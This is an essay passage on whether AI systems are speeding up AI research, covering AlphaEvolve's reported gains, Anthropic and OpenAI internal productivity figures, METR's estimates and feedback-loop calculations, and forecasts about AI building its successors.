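The cycle is the same as in Koza's genetic programming, but the language model has learned from a lot of existing code, so its changes are more likely to be sensible than random swaps are. People may still have to work hard to set up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

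Google reported gains from using AlphaEvolve on its own computers and models.

| Where Google used it | What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The rule for assigning jobs to computers | Recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity |
| Model training | Low-level code for multiplying large tables of numbers | The code ran 23 percent faster, and training time for Google's Gemini models fell by 1 percent |
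| Graphics chips | Low-level code for a central step in language models | Up to 32.5 percent faster |
| Google's AI chips | An arithmetic circuit | A slightly simpler circuit for an upcoming chip |

AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so by shortening Gemini's training it slightly sped up the making of its own successor, something Koza's programs never did.

However, making the multiplication code 23 percent faster cut training time by only 1 percent. This implies that the code took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent. If training efficiency triples every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, a 1 percent saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. A laboratory would need about 109 such savings in a year to match that rate.

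A single saving also does very little to help find the next one. Suppose a month of searching finds a 1 percent saving, and the laboratory spends the freed computing power on more searching. The next month's search might then find a saving of 1.01 percent. If savings never became harder to find, even this small feedback would lead to runaway growth after about eight years. But a scheduling rule can only recover idle capacity, and once it has, further gains depend on the system finding new things to improve.

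### Easy gains and hard ones

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

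This is strong evidence that the models have become much better at optimising code. But Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and should not be read as a speed-up in real training.

METR tested AI models on a task with much less room for improvement. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that did not work. METR gave six AI models code that was already highly optimised and up to $10,000 each to spend, and they made only small contributions.

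A fourfold speed-up equals about 139 successive gains of 1 percent. A person can achieve a fourfold speed-up on Anthropic's starting code in a day, but at 16 hours for each 1 percent gain, it would take more than a year of full-time work. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different code, but it suggests that a large speed-up on unoptimised code can be very misleading.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it may clear them in an afternoon and then have nothing left to pick, so the harvest speeds up only once. For the harvest to keep speeding up, the extra apples would have to bring in enough money to buy a taller robot, and the extra apples that robot picked would have to bring in enough to buy a still taller one.

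Some machine inventions also work only in the experiment that produced them. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem, and their methods closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and perfect supervision. The agents' methods closed 97 percent, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, but the agents designed every experiment.

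The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A count of machine discoveries would still include it, but much of the gain was lost between the experiment and a working successor, so the agents' operational closure, in Burtsev's terms, was low.

### What the laboratories count

The most detailed figures on work inside AI companies come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). All are self-reported, and each measures something different.

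| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80 percent | Share of new lines in its production code that it can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Lines of code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About 4 times | Median guess by 130 research staff of how much more they produce with AI |
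| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26 percent | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company also expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than the fourfold estimate. To make that estimate, staff have to imagine how much they would have done without AI, which is difficult. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

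The 26 percent figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least collaborated closely with people, but none was at AL5.

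The same index could fit a small or a large speedup in a laboratory's research. Suppose the percentages refer to the time each kind of work used to take. Claude now leads 26 percent, collaborates on 64 percent and leaves 10 percent to people. If the work Claude leads takes people no time but collaboration saves none, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. If collaboration also makes its share of the work four times as fast, research goes nearly four times as fast.

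The index can also rise quickly when a model improves only slightly, if many tasks were just below the "leads" level and all pass it at once. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks from internal messages and documents, so a newer model might also rate the same work differently.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, including some jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

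eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 days of agent work shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the count. OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a great deal.

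Some of OpenAI's other evidence comes closer to showing that agents saved time. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding advice sessions because agents could solve many of the problems. That frees people for other work, though OpenAI did not estimate how much time was saved.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement too. It chose 129 moments because a researcher had made a poor decision, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models were improving, but these results do not show that they had better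 judgement than the researchers.

Outsiders can check few of these figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have.

### Whether research goes faster

An increase in coding does not always produce an equal increase in finished software. Suppose developers do three times as much coding with AI but release only one and a half times as many products. Each release then takes twice as much coding as before.

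Some of the extra code might go into better products or longer projects. But work can also pile up at a later step. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and staff came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

Machines also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer supervising it thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. No one was going to spend that long on it, so Claude did not save four years of work or bring the next model four years closer.

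Anthropic's assessment of its overall pace is much more cautious than its staff's estimates of their output. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made AI research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

This can be true even if the staff really do produce four times as much. Research also needs computing power, which the staff's faster work does not increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has that weight in research and its share stays constant, multiplying it by 4 multiplies research input by:

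4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6

A research organisation whose staff work four times as fast could therefore still move at less than twice its old pace. But 1.6 times is a large increase, and failing to double is not evidence that AI has had no effect.

The newest measurement comes from a METR report on Anthropic, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a late-2026 essay in the economics newsletter Noahpinion. METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent.

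That percentage is a share of the increase in progress, not of all progress. Suppose progress rose from 10 units a year to 15. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, it added 4 units, and progress without it would have been 11 units. AI would then have made progress about 36 percent faster, which fits Anthropic's statement that its research was not yet going twice as fast.

METR's finding is the most direct evidence so far that machine work has sped up the making of better machines. It rests on Anthropic's private measure of AI capability and other data that outsiders cannot see, and METR calls the 80 percent a guess. Even if the finding is right, the speedup could be a one-off gain, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would require AI to keep raising the pace.

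The public record is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic points out that the length of software task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, where it used to double every seven. That is a real acceleration, but a self-reinforcing loop would shorten the doubling time repeatedly. If the doubling time stays at four months, growth is exponential again, only faster.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that no such explosion is imminent. Noahpinion summarises four reasons: in OpenAI's data, agents automate only short pieces of research; each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the last; faster progress will need exponentially more money and computing power; and Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

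METR's report now counts against the last reason, at least for Anthropic. The first reason describes 2026 accurately, but it may not hold for long, because agents have quickly moved on to longer tasks. The argument about diminishing returns matters more, because the ability to do longer tasks does not by itself answer it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last.

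The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. Machines went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems partly by persistently trying many approachable ideas, and he expects the same method to work in AI research. The comparison is reasonable for improvements that take little computing power to test, but weaker for ideas that each need a large training run, because trying many of them takes a great deal of computing power.

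### The strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three parts and multiply them. Progress can keep accelerating without added human effort or computing power if:

return on research × research gained per point of AI capability × points gained from better software > 1

They put the return on research, *r*, at about 1. The last term is about 6.5, equivalent to the earlier figure of 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of software efficiency. The threshold for the middle term is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15 percent to meet the threshold.

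Their estimate of the actual gain, 9 percent per point, comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies in early 2025 did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The whole product is then about 0.6, so progress would not keep accelerating on its own.

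The 9 percent figure is probably too high, because it equates a gain in the staff's output with a gain in all research input. If labour counts for a third of that input, as in the earlier calculation, the gain is only 1.6-fold over 16 points, or about 3 percent per point. But the return on research could be higher or lower than 1, depending on how fast training efficiency improves.

| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | Strength of the feedback at 9 percent per point | Strength at 3 percent per point |
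|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, using the highest estimate of software progress and the staff's unadjusted guesses. METR's two researchers on the project describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, which seems right. Still, for most plausible values, the feedback seems to have been too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

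But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose AI raised productivity to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points, then to four times the original level over the last six. The average gain is still 9 percent per point, but the gain over the last six is about 18 percent per point, enough to pass the threshold if *r* is 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

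OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would probably not do this unless the agents were becoming more useful. But counting staff alone then underestimates how fast research input is growing. If software progress has not sped up to match, the return on research has fallen.

The feedback could also pass the threshold and then weaken. Machines should help most where a computer can check an improvement with little computation, as with AlphaEvolve's low-level code. Testing a new model architecture takes much more. If machines quickly perfected the parts that are easy to check, the remaining parts would limit further progress, and the acceleration would be brief.

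Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power. With computing power fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing power also increases. The limit may be weaker than past progress suggests, because companies that kept buying larger computers had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well on small ones.

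More computers could come from the AI business itself. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation, mainly for simplicity and because they expect it to be slower. Including it would make acceleration easier to reach, though the acceleration would then depend on investors and chip factories as well as machine inventors.

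A loop inside AI research might not carry over to other inventions either. Machines could quickly get better at the narrow skills needed to optimise software while improving much more slowly at messier work. They might then transform mathematics and programming but do little to speed up medicine or manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a method that lets machines learn other skills quickly.

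### What researchers expect next

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters about acceleration instead. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 percent. The newer evidence might have raised those numbers. But Clark and the forecasters could both be right, because machines might do all the work of building their successors while limited computing power and harder problems kept progress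 from tripling its pace.
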